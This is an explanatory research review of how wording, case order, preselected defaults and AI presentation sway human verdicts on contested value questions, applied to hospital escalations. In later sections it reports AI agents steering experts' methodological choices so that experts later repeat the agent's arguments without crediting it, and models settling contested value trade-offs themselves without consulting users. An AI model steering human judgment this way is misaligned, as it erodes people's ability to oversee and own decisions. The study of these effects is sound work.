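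The two labels led to the same treatment in the simulation, but they may not convey the same information. "Allow natural death" suggests that the patient is dying anyway, while "do not resuscitate" could suggest withholding resuscitation that would work. Some participants may therefore have drawn different conclusions about the patient's chances of survival.

In the same simulation, 56 per cent chose resuscitation whether the question was what the patient would want or what the relative wanted. But Spectrum Healthcare's *DNR by another name* reports that 64 per cent chose it when the doctor said that most people do, and 48 per cent when the doctor said that most people do not. This 16-point gap is larger than the 12-point difference, but it is not strictly a framing effect, because what other families chose is a new fact. Barnato suggested that people who know little themselves may take others'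 choices as evidence that those others know something.

### The order of the cases

Trolley problems give the clearest evidence on order. In *Switch*, a bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In *Push*, the bystander shoves someone into its path. People judge *Push* more harshly on average, but many rate the two acts as equally good or bad, and the number who do depends on which case they read first.

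Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers are less susceptible to this than other people. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Instability of Philosophers' Judgments*, gives the share of each group who rated the two acts as equally good or bad:

| | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
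| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The differences between the groups could be chance, but nothing suggests that training protected the philosophers. Results were similar for cases about moral luck and for cases that compared harming with failing to help.

These philosophers may not have been experts on the particular cases, or may have answered in haste. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested both possibilities with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Participants rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 meaning neither. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or *Drop*, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track.

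| | Average if judged first | Average if judged second | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People who had just condemned Push or Drop judged Switch more harshly, and the average moved from the good side of the scale to slightly past the midpoint. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a d of 0.62 would be a gap of about 24 percentage points. Judgments of Push moved much less. Schwitzgebel's 2011 explanation of this pattern was that intuitions about Switch are less stable and tend to shift to match what people have said about Push.

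Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the others. Their judgments also differed, with only 39 per cent rating the two cases alike, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said that they were experts on trolley problems or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand, although these groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate reduction.

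Participants answered the first case before they saw the second, so this is what Horne and Livengood call an updating effect. Learning could in principle explain it, but 77 per cent of the philosophers already knew both trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. It is hard to believe that reading Push again taught them much about Switch.

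The 2015 study did not reproduce an earlier effect of order on the principles philosophers endorse. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. In 2015 the shares were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Order seems to affect verdicts on cases more reliably than it affects the principles people use to defend those verdicts.

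The same participants also read a disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear accident. In whichever they read first, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording mentioned deaths and 32 per cent when it mentioned lives saved. Among the other academics, the shares were 83 and 43 per cent. Answers to the second problem moved towards the choice that the first wording had favoured. Of the philosophers, 62 per cent had said they were familiar with framing effects.

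### Preselected answers

Some of the best evidence on defaults comes from patients making real decisions about their own care. An advance directive records how a person wants to be treated if they become too ill to say. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals For End-Of-Life Care*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 132 people with incurable chest diseases one of three directives. One had comfort already marked as the goal of care, another had longer life marked, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could change a marked answer by crossing it out and initialling a different one.

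A larger trial with 515 seriously ill patients, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), repeated the comparison. These are the shares who chose comfort:

| | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Longer life marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, completed forms | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| 2013, everyone assigned a form | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 2020, completed forms | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
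| 2020, everyone assigned a form | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

Among completed forms, the gap between the two defaults was 34 points in the first trial and 26 in the second. The figures for all patients are lower because they count patients who never returned a form as not having chosen comfort. This preserves the randomized groups but hides most of the default's effect on those who answered. The figures for completed forms are the better comparison for reviewers who must all give a verdict.

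The mark may not explain the whole gap. In the 2013 trial, the marked answer also came first on the list, so the two default forms differed in order too. The unmarked form listed comfort first, so comparing it with the comfort default isolates the effect of the mark, which was 16 points. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two influences with 179 cancer patients in China, who knew that their answers would not affect their treatment. With comfort listed first in both forms, 14 of 43 patients chose it when it was marked and 7 of 43 when it was not. Ye and colleagues found that order alone did not shape the overall goal of care, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

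#### What happens when people learn about the default

After the 2013 trial, an investigator phoned the 95 patients who had returned a form, explained how the defaults worked, read their choices back to them and asked whether they wanted to change anything. None of them changed a choice about care. Two decided to reconsider, but one submitted a new form that changed only who was authorised to decide for him, and the other never submitted one.

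Halpern and colleagues conclude that patients may not have deep-seated preferences about the end of life. The results fit that view, but the patients also had practical reasons not to change their answers. A valid directive needed two witnesses or a notary, and some patients may not have wanted to admit that a mark on a form had influenced them.

People seem less sure of choices made with a default. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) paired 1,706 people as imaginary patients and spouses. Preselecting comfort care on a form roughly doubled the odds that a patient would ask for it. The pairs then imagined that the patient was dying but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a grandchild. Participants were more likely to override a request for comfort care if the form had preselected it. They also reported less confidence in the choices on these forms, which statistically explained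 part of the difference. The experiment did not vary confidence directly, so something else may have caused both the lower confidence and the additional overrides.

#### The average default effect

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 data sets with 73,675 participants in total, comparing people's choices when they had to decline an option with their choices when they had to request it. The average effect of the default was d = 0.68. In the 38 data sets with a yes-or-no choice, the default changed the share choosing the option by an average of 27 percentage points. Effects varied widely across the 58 data sets, with 46 clearly positive, ten indistinguishable from zero and two clearly negative.

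Defaults influenced choices more when people took them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. If the hospital's screen preselects leaving patient A in the bed, people could take that default as both.

Comparing two opposite defaults does not show which of them changes people's answers. In an organ-donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82 per cent agreed to donate when donating was the default and 42 per cent when not donating was the default. With no default, 79 per cent agreed, so nearly all of the 40-point gap came from the default against donating. In the advance-directive trials, results for the form with nothing preselected fell roughly halfway between those for the other two. A hospital needs to test a version with nothing preselected to find out which pattern applies to its own question.

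#### Do default effects survive correction for publication bias?

Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for missing studies and found that, if anything, large effects were underreported. Adding eight hypothetical studies to fill the gap raised their average to 0.80. A 2022 review of 447 effects of *nudges*, changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open, reported a much lower average of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed that review's data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and reduced the average to 0.04.

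Defaults belong to a category that Maier and colleagues call "structure". Its average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Using only the most precise result from each study gave 0.23. On an evenly split question, effects of 0.12 and 0.23 mean gaps of 5 and 9 points. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence on structure as undecided, but they found evidence against an average effect for the other two categories, information and assistance.

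The "default" category covers much more than preselected answers. The defaults in a copy of the data on R-universe, a site that hosts statistical software, include a study of how the elongation of a glass affects how much people pour. A corrected average over such different experiments is weak evidence about the effect of a preselected mark on a hospital form.

Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, reports on a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, with more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect of nudges was also indistinguishable from zero after correction, and the synthesis found no reliable way to identify the nudges that work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero does not mean that nudges have no effect. The models used in the 2022 corrections also imply that the true effects vary widely, with a standard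 deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. They assume that these effects are spread symmetrically, so when few negative results appear in print, they produce a high estimate of how many went unpublished. If most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones, the correction is too large.

Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 under Maier and colleagues' model. This is weaker support for nudging than it may seem, because the positive effects would still average about 0.24 if the true effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.3.

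For a hospital testing its questions, however, the spread of effects matters more than the average. The hospital wants to know whether a default changes its verdicts at all, so a 10-point effect in either direction is a problem, whereas a government that wants more people to save needs a default that works in the intended direction.

### The form of the answer

The form in which reviewers must give a verdict can matter as much as how the question describes the patients. Across the six studies in *Moral preference reversals* (719 participants in total), the act that participants morally preferred changed with the task. A poster by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives detailed figures.

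In one experiment, 305 people rated a direct, gruesome killing that saved 100 lives, an indirect killing that saved five, or both. Among people who saw only one, the direct killing scored clearly worse, at 0.13 against 1.32 for the indirect killing. People who saw both rated the direct killing 0.59 and the indirect one 0.50. The change in the gap is statistically clear, but the final difference is so small that the preference disappeared more than it reversed. This is probably because saving 100 lives seems more impressive next to saving five than on its own.

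The change was larger when people had to supply a number. Some participants chose which of the two killings was more right, and picked the direct one in 60 per cent of cases. Others saw the same pairs with one number of lives missing, and filled in the number that would make the acts equally right. Judging by those numbers, they considered the direct killing better in 92 per cent of cases. When 134 students did both tasks about two weeks apart, the shares were 53 per cent for choosing and 86 per cent for filling in the number.

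The poster's d of 1.26 for the first of these comparisons is not directly comparable with the 0.50 for wording, because it is based on each person's average over six pairs of cases. Such averages vary less than single answers, which makes d larger. The gap of 32 points is a fairer measure. The two tasks may also not be equivalent for everyone. Someone who thinks no number of lives could justify a gruesome killing can say so by choosing the other act, but has no obvious number to write down.

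Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found the same pattern in three studies with 500 lay people. Participants compared a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. They put more weight on effectiveness when filling in a number than when choosing or rating, and more when they saw both treatments together than one after the other. A hospital that asks reviewers how many extra years of life B would need to deserve the bed may therefore get a different decision from one that asks whether to move A.

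Seeing related cases together can also make judgments more consistent. *Fallible but improvable*, a study presented in 2026, asked people to judge pairs of morally equivalent cases and then let them answer again. In its main experiment, with 1,313 participants, 62 per cent of the first pairs of answers were inconsistent. The study counts a one-point difference on a six-point scale as an inconsistency, so part of this is probably ordinary retest disagreement. On the second attempt, people fully resolved 52 per cent of their inconsistencies when both cases were on one screen, and 38 per cent when they were on separate screens. Many inconsistencies remained even among people who had openly recognised them.

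### Which lever moves verdicts most?

The table puts the main results on one scale. An asterisk marks figures converted from ratings or from d for an evenly split question.

| What changed | Who answered | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" or "blameworthy" (O'Hara and colleagues) | Online volunteers | 6* |
| "Do not resuscitate" or "allow natural death" | People deciding for an imagined patient | 12 |
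| Good or bad results, average (McDonald and colleagues) | Mixed | 20*, or 9* after correction |
| Lives saved or deaths (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | Philosophers | 47 |
| Push judged first or second (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | Academics | 7* |
| Switch judged first or second (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | Academics | 24* |
| Comfort or longer life preselected, 2020 trial | Seriously ill patients | 26 |
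| Choosing or filling in a number (Landy and colleagues) | Online volunteers | 32 |

Comparing results across experiments can't show whether wording, order or defaults have the largest effect, because each experiment used different cases and people. Comparisons within one experiment are safer. In O'Hara and colleagues' trolley cases, putting the side-track case first instead of last changed the average rating by 1.17 points on the nine-point scale, about three times the largest overall difference between adjectives. Among the academics Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, describing deaths instead of lives saved had a larger effect than the order of the trolley cases. Wording therefore had a smaller effect than order when it changed a single term, and a larger effect when it changed how people saw the whole choice.

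How far judgments move depends at least as much on the question as on whether wording, order or defaults are changed. In the same experiment, order moved judgments of Switch more than three times as far as judgments of Push. On average, people rated Switch close to the midpoint and Push clearly on the bad side of it. Questions that divide opinion also have more people near the threshold between yes and no, so an equal shift in their leanings changes more verdicts. Escalated cases tend to be close, so they are likely to be of this kind. Having lives at stake, by contrast, made little difference in McDonald and colleagues' review.

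### From volunteers to accountable reviewers

In most of these experiments, participants' choices had no real consequences. The advance-directive trials are the main exception, and defaults had about as large an effect there as in the average default study. Real stakes therefore do not remove the influence of a default, at least when people are choosing for themselves. The experiments on wording and order include no comparable test.

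Professional training also seems to protect people little from these effects. Philosophers did no better than other academics, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more prone than students to the framing effect in the disease problem. Students and other participants differed little in McDonald and colleagues' review. Doctors and nurses are therefore unlikely to be immune, but none of these results concerns people who judge similar cases every week.

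The larger unknown is how accountability changes these effects, since none of these experiments required participants to defend a verdict to colleagues or a patient's family. Having to give reasons might make reviewers notice that a wording has swayed them, but it might also make them keep the preselected answer if that is easier to defend. The academics who spent twice as long on each case were just as susceptible to order, so extra care alone may not help much.

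Framing may also change answers more than it changes outcomes. In the 2020 trial, the default altered what patients wrote but not how many days they spent out of hospital, where they died or what their inpatient care cost. Relatives and doctors make further decisions between a directive and a treatment, and Cloughesy and colleagues' results suggest that they may overrule choices influenced by a default. If the hospital acts on the reviewers' verdict on the bed within minutes, nobody has a similar chance to overrule it.

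## What is known when an AI system presents the choice?

In almost all of those experiments, a researcher wrote the question and no AI system took part. The closest test of how an AI system affects human judgment on questions with no answer to look up is *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a randomized trial from the AI company Anthropic. In the trial, 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent whose opinions the researchers had set by coin flip.

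Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the members of an invented farming cooperative. They then recommended either expanding the programme or ending it. To get that far they had to settle four questions of method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other |
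|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Each farm equally |
| Final recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

An expert could defend either option in each row, and the choices are less technical than they look. Suppose one farm that grows 900 tonnes a year gains 10 per cent from the programme, while nine farms that grow 100 tonnes each lose 5 per cent. If farms are weighted by production, the programme raised output by 2.5 per cent. If each farm counts equally, the average farm lost 3.5 per cent. Statistics cannot settle whether the cooperative should care more about tonnes or about members. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*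 (2026) acknowledges that such decisions often depend on the experience and values of the person making them.

A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. According to a German news article, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Nobody told the analysts that the agent's views were random, and none of them guessed.

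### Why 86 per cent and 72 points are the same result

On the four questions of method, the analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the same result on another scale. Let pA be the share who choose option A when the agent favours A, and pB the share who choose A when the agent favours B. If the coin lands each way half the time,

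agreement = ½pA + ½(1 − pB) = ½ + ½(pA − pB).

The effect of the lean is pA − pB, which equals 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. An agent that the analysts ignored would still have scored 50 per cent agreement, because half of its random opinions would have matched the analysts' own choices.

Sampling error aside, the 72 points mean that the flip share, the share of decisions that depended on the agent's lean, is at least 72 per cent. In at most 28 of every 100 decisions, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and the coin would have matched about 14 of those choices by luck. Analysts therefore chose what the agent favoured in about 86 of every 100 decisions, and the lean caused at least 72 of those 86 choices, or 84 per cent. By comparison, defaults move the average yes-or-no choice by 27 points.

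When the agent disagreed with an opinion that analysts had already stated, 60 per cent of them changed sides. The disagreement accounts for 53 percentage points of this, which implies that about 7 per cent changed sides when the agent agreed. That 7 per cent is a baseline, like retest disagreement in a framing test. In 77 per cent of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken one, so these figures probably rest on a few dozen cases.

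### The final recommendation

The agent's lean on the last decision moved the recommendation by only 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong about 7 per cent of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. The lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more willing to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.110).

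Neither result is good evidence that the analysts resisted the agent at the end. With about 25 people in each group, a plain comparison of shares would detect a true gap of 17 percentage points less than a quarter of the time. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation earlier. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on method correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

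A hospital could have the same problem before any reviewer reads the word "give" or "take". If its AI system prepares the case file, it may compare patients A and B by their chance of leaving hospital alive or by the years they would have left to live. When A does better on one measure and B on the other, the system has already made much of the decision by choosing the measure. A test that varied only the verb would find the verdicts stable and miss this effect.

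### What the analysts said afterwards

When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent of analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI does not fully reveal its influence.

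The trial does not establish that the experts followed the agent without noticing, as KIberblick claimed in its headline. People convinced by an argument usually cite the argument rather than whoever supplied it, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a hospital could not rely on its reviewers' written reasons to tell whether the presentation of a case had swayed them, because those reasons may have come from the presentation.

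### Why the trial is not a framing test

The agent gave analysts reasons for one option and seldom explained why a competent colleague might prefer the other, so analysts who saw it favour different options had read different material. By the standards of framing research, these were emphasis frames at best, not equivalent wordings of the same information. An analyst who acts on a reason she finds convincing is not being inconsistent, even if the opposite reason would have convinced her equally an hour earlier. In 39 per cent of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deferring to the agent, but that still leaves most decisions unexplained.

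The decisions were also analytical, even if some involved implicit value judgments, and nobody's life or access to a bed depended on them. The agent never handed over a case it could not decide. It worked alongside the analyst from the start, which gave it far more opportunity to influence her than a single escalated question would.

Another limit is that the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming programmes, and just under a third had two years' experience or less. Experienced intensive-care staff might hold firmer views about beds than these analysts did about farming programmes. The researchers also registered their analysis plan publicly only after the first 17 of the 50 participants had started. The late registration could hardly explain an effect of 72 points. It is more of a concern for the 17-point result, where a small change in the analysis could move p across the cut-off.

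The researchers had instructed the agent to take sides, but when they ran it without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Ordinary use may therefore be worse than the trial in one respect. In the trial, the agent pushed different analysts in different directions, depending on coin flips, so the pushes tended to cancel out across the group. If every reviewer at the hospital consulted the same uninstructed system, it would push nearly all of them the same way, and adding more reviewers would not cancel this out.

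### The note that comes with the case

An escalation needs some explanation of why a person is being asked, and that explanation can influence the verdict even if it contains no argument. In the wildlife-photograph experiment by Bondi and colleagues, participants were told for each photograph that the AI had deferred, what the AI predicted, both, or neither. Every participant judged 20 photographs with each of these four messages, and the AI had in fact deferred on all 80.

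Accuracy rose when the message mentioned the deferral but left out the prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that showing people a prediction on an ambiguous case can do harm. Their choice of photographs made this likely, because they balanced the set so that the AI was right about half of the photographs with animals and half of those without. Its predictions were therefore no better than chance, but participants had good reason to trust them because the AI had been right nine times out of ten in the practice round. A real system's predictions on the cases it defers may be better than chance.

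The messages may also have affected one another. Someone who had just seen several photographs marked as deferred could conclude that the AI was confident about the unmarked ones, although it was not. A system that sent the same note with every case would not create this contrast, so its note might have a larger or smaller effect.

At the hospital, the equivalent messages would be "the system could not decide" and "the system could not decide, but leans towards B". The extra clause works much like a preselected answer, but it is also true information that some reviewers will want to take into account, so a change in their verdicts would not be a pure framing effect. The hospital also cannot simply copy the message that worked for photographs, because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did worse with a similar one.

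Reviewers may also respond to the source of a suggestion regardless of its content. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the two by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They also varied, independently of the label, whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, so that a general preference for leniency could not be mistaken for an effect of the label.

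The hospital could copy the design by adding the suggestion "move A" to some copies of a case and "keep A" to others, and attributing each suggestion to either a colleague or the AI system. The hospital would learn which source its reviewers follow, but not which one they should.

### The mix of cases in the queue

Deferral also determines the mix of cases a reviewer sees, and the galaxy experiment suggested that a lopsided mix can lower accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues examined how lopsided the mix becomes by testing three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3 per cent of the training images. When the systems deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the rare ones.

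In the galaxy experiment's mostly smooth queue, participants recognised 62 per cent of the smooth galaxies and 86 per cent of the others. They therefore called about 57 per cent of the images smooth when 90 per cent were, so their answers were closer to an even split than the images were. In the mostly non-smooth queue, people likewise did worst on the class they saw most. Accuracy did not fall during the session, so tiredness is an unlikely cause.

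Pesenti and colleagues suspect a *test-taker's effect*, named after students who begin to doubt a correct answer because the last few answers were also "C". In both lopsided queues, the longer a participant had been giving the same answer, the more likely a switch to the other answer was to be wrong. This pattern did not appear in the balanced queue. The analysis was exploratory, and they do not regard it as conclusive.

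A reviewer of bed disputes might do the same. If the first nine patients waiting for a bed all have strong claims, she may grow uneasy about saying yes nine times in a row and refuse the tenth, whom she would have admitted on another day. Part of this influence could be reasonable, because nine urgent cases may teach her what urgency looks like. We cannot tell from the galaxy results how large the effect would be here. It could be smaller because bed disputes give her reasons on which to base a verdict, which an image of a galaxy does not, or larger because she will never learn that a verdict was wrong.

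### Wording and reliance on the AI

Wording might affect how far a reviewer trusts the AI system, as well as the verdict. The evidence comes from a game in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023), in which 400 recruits searched for the best setting of two dials with 24 positions each (576 combinations). They could learn a combination's score only by trying it. They played two rounds alone, then two in which an AI helper controlled one of the dials.

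Some participants saw their scores as points gained, and others as points lost. Half of the participants also saw the best score they could reach, which served as an *anchor*, a starting figure that tends to pull later judgments towards it. The framing and the anchor both affected how people worked with the helper and predicted how well they did. Some people, especially those who saw losses, seem to have trusted the helper too much and scored worse as a result. The helper was a deliberately simple program that tried settings partly at random, with a short delay added to make it seem busy.

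If this carries over to the hospital, the wording "take the bed from A" would both make A's loss vivid and make reviewers more willing to accept whatever the system suggested. A factorial design with two wordings and two suggestions could test for this interaction.

The dial game is a weak guide to disputes over beds because, unlike them, it has a best setting. Everyone also did the rounds with the helper last, so it is hard to separate the effect of help from the effect of practice.

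### From the answer to the menu

An AI system can avoid recommending anything and still shape the decision. Consider two people who must choose one of five restaurants together and have rated each from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of ratings | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

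C wins if the rule is to maximise the sum of the ratings, and D wins if the rule is to make the less satisfied person as happy as possible. The ratings don't determine which rule to use. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, on 1,200 conflicts of this kind. Half the conflicts used invented ratings and half used real film ratings.

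When the prompt did not mention who should choose the rule, the models recommended an option 93 to 98 per cent of the time. They did not agree on a rule. With invented ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest sum in 95.5 per cent of its recommendations, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 43.9 per cent. When the prompt left the trade-off to the users and told the model to consult them, each model responded in at least 99.9 per cent of cases by explaining how different rules led to different options and asking which rule to use, instead of recommending an option. Du calls this *structured deferral*.

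Under the same instruction, when both people had the same favourite, the models recommended it in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, so they were not simply refusing to answer. But they had to be told to consult the users. Without such an instruction, a system may settle the value question itself, leaving no escalation to test.

When a model asks a person to decide between C and D, it can still influence the decision through which rules it lists, what it calls them and which it puts first. It could describe the second rule as "the fairest option" or as "letting the less satisfied person decide", and people might well respond differently. The hospital's system could list three principles for the bed: the most years of life gained, the best chance of survival, and loyalty to patients already under treatment. If two of these favour B, a reviewer who finds all three equally attractive and picks one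 at random would give B the bed two times in three. If the system merged the two medical principles into "the greatest benefit", B would get it half the time.

In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, adding or removing a principle changes the options, so the resulting shift is not a framing effect, whereas renaming or reordering the same principles changes only the presentation. A hospital that tested only wording and order on a fixed menu would miss the effect of which principles are included, which may be larger than the effect of either. The size of that effect on people is unknown because Du studied the models and did not ask people to answer the menus.

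The models' own choices were also unstable. Du ran an identical prompt twice without saying who should choose the rule, and the selected option changed in 8 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude. When Du presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurant, the figure rose to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 18 per cent for Qwen but stayed at 20 per cent for Claude, so the presentation seems to have affected the first two models. If menus of options vary in the same way, a hospital whose system writes each question afresh may unintentionally be giving its reviewers different versions.

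### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have taken value questions that an AI system had escalated, put each one to human reviewers in several equivalent versions, and counted the verdicts that changed. The existing studies each have some of the necessary parts:

| | People answer | No correct answer | An AI selects or presents the case | Only the presentation differs |
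|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and trolley problems | Yes | Yes | No | Largely |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for questions of method | Yes | No, the arguments differ |
| Bondi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No, the message adds facts |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No, the mix of cases differs |
| Gurney and colleagues | Yes | No | An AI helps with the search | Yes, for gains and losses |
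| Du | No, models do | Yes | Yes | Yes, for restaurants and travel |

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested language models in two games, one about how much to take from a shared resource and one about how much to contribute to a common project. In both games, a pre-filled default answer shifted the models' choices towards it. The effect was weaker when the prompt presented the default as something the models were permitted to use, and the same model could follow a default closely under one wording and almost ignore it after a trivial rephrasing. Simulated reviewers would therefore be a poor substitute for human ones, because the result would depend on how the simulation was worded.

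Wording, order and defaults change people's answers to value questions that researchers wrote, from which we can infer that they will also affect escalated verdicts when an AI system selects the case and writes the question. It is fairly safe to assume that such effects exist, because training and extra thought did little to reduce them in earlier experiments, and nothing about receiving a case from an AI seems likely to remove them. The Anthropic trial also showed that experts can be highly responsive to an AI agent when several answers are defensible, though it tested arguments and not wording.

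The inference about the size of the framing effect is much weaker. AI systems defer difficult cases, and verdicts on those should be easier to move. The volunteers who labelled the original wildlife photographs were individually right about 96 per cent of the time, while Bondi and colleagues' participants, who saw only deferred photographs, were right about 60 per cent of the time. The two groups differed in other ways, but the difficulty of the cases must explain much of the gap. But telling reviewers that the system could not decide may make them read more carefully. Nobody has measured either influence for value questions.

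The Anthropic trial could supply the missing evidence with only modest changes. The coin flip would decide between two wordings of the same facts instead of two sets of arguments, and the questions would come from cases an AI system had escalated. The trial would also need many more people. With 25 reviewers per version, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a framing effect on a single question only if verdicts on the two versions differ by nearly 40 percentage points.

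## How can an unstable escalation be detected?

An *unstable escalation* is one whose outcome changes, or probably would, under another version of the same question. A hospital with one bed to fill and a few reviewers cannot run a proper experiment on every case, so it has to decide which sign of instability to look for and how much evidence it needs before flagging a case.

### Changed verdicts and changed outcomes

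The number of verdicts that flip does not by itself determine whether the outcome changes. In the hospital's example, support for moving patient A falls from 62 to 44 per cent and the majority reverses, although perhaps only 18 reviewers in 100 would flip. A fall from 51 to 49 per cent would also reverse the majority, and could take only two flips in 100. A fall from 95 to 60 per cent would take at least 35 flips in 100 but leave the majority unchanged.

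The number of people who decide matters too. Suppose the hospital draws a new panel at random for each decision and follows its majority:

| Who decides | Chance of moving A after "give" | Chance of moving A after "take" |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 62% | 44% |
| Panel of 5 | 72% | 39% |
| Panel of 25 | 89% | 27% |

Adding reviewers usually makes a decision more reliable, but when the wording changes which answer most reviewers favour, it makes the decision depend more on the wording, because a large panel is more likely to return the majority answer for the wording it sees. When the majority is the same under both wordings, a larger panel helps. For example, if 95 per cent of reviewers would say yes under one wording and 60 per cent under the other, the wording changes the chance of a yes by 35 points for one reviewer and by about 15 points for a majority vote of 25.

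### Three rules for raising a flag

The strictest rule flags a case if any reviewer who answers both versions changes her verdict. It applies a test from Bernheim and Rangel to one person. They say that someone *unambiguously chooses* x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They advise respecting such choices and accepting that the rest are ambiguous. A reviewer who says yes to "give" and no to "take" has not unambiguously chosen either patient.

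Adding a version can make a clear choice ambiguous but never the reverse, so a hospital that tests enough versions will flag nearly everything. Bernheim and Rangel recognise this danger and let an analyst leave out situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, though they want a justification for each omission.

In practice the rule may leave less undecided than this suggests. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2017) applied it to 102 students choosing between payment plans. About half made conflicting choices, but even for them the rule left an average of only 1.32 options per menu. This is less reassuring for a yes-or-no question, because a single conflict leaves both options, while on a longer menu the rule can still exclude some options for an inconsistent person.

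The rule also raises many false alarms. If five reviewers answer both wordings and 14 per cent of people would change their answer even to an unchanged question, the hospital will flag 53 per cent of the questions on which wording has no influence. It will flag 75 per cent of the questions on which 24 per cent of reviewers change their verdict, the rate in its own within-person test. It will miss cases in which reviewers remember their first answer and repeat it.

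A second rule compares the outcomes directly and flags a case if the majority differs between versions. With 100 reviewers per version, it would catch the hospital's reversal about 90 per cent of the time. It gives false alarms when votes are close. If 55 per cent of all reviewers would say yes to either wording, two samples of 100 will still produce different majorities about 30 per cent of the time, and if opinion is evenly split, half the time. The rule also misses cases like the one with shares of 95 and 60 per cent, where a single reviewer's decision would often depend on the wording.

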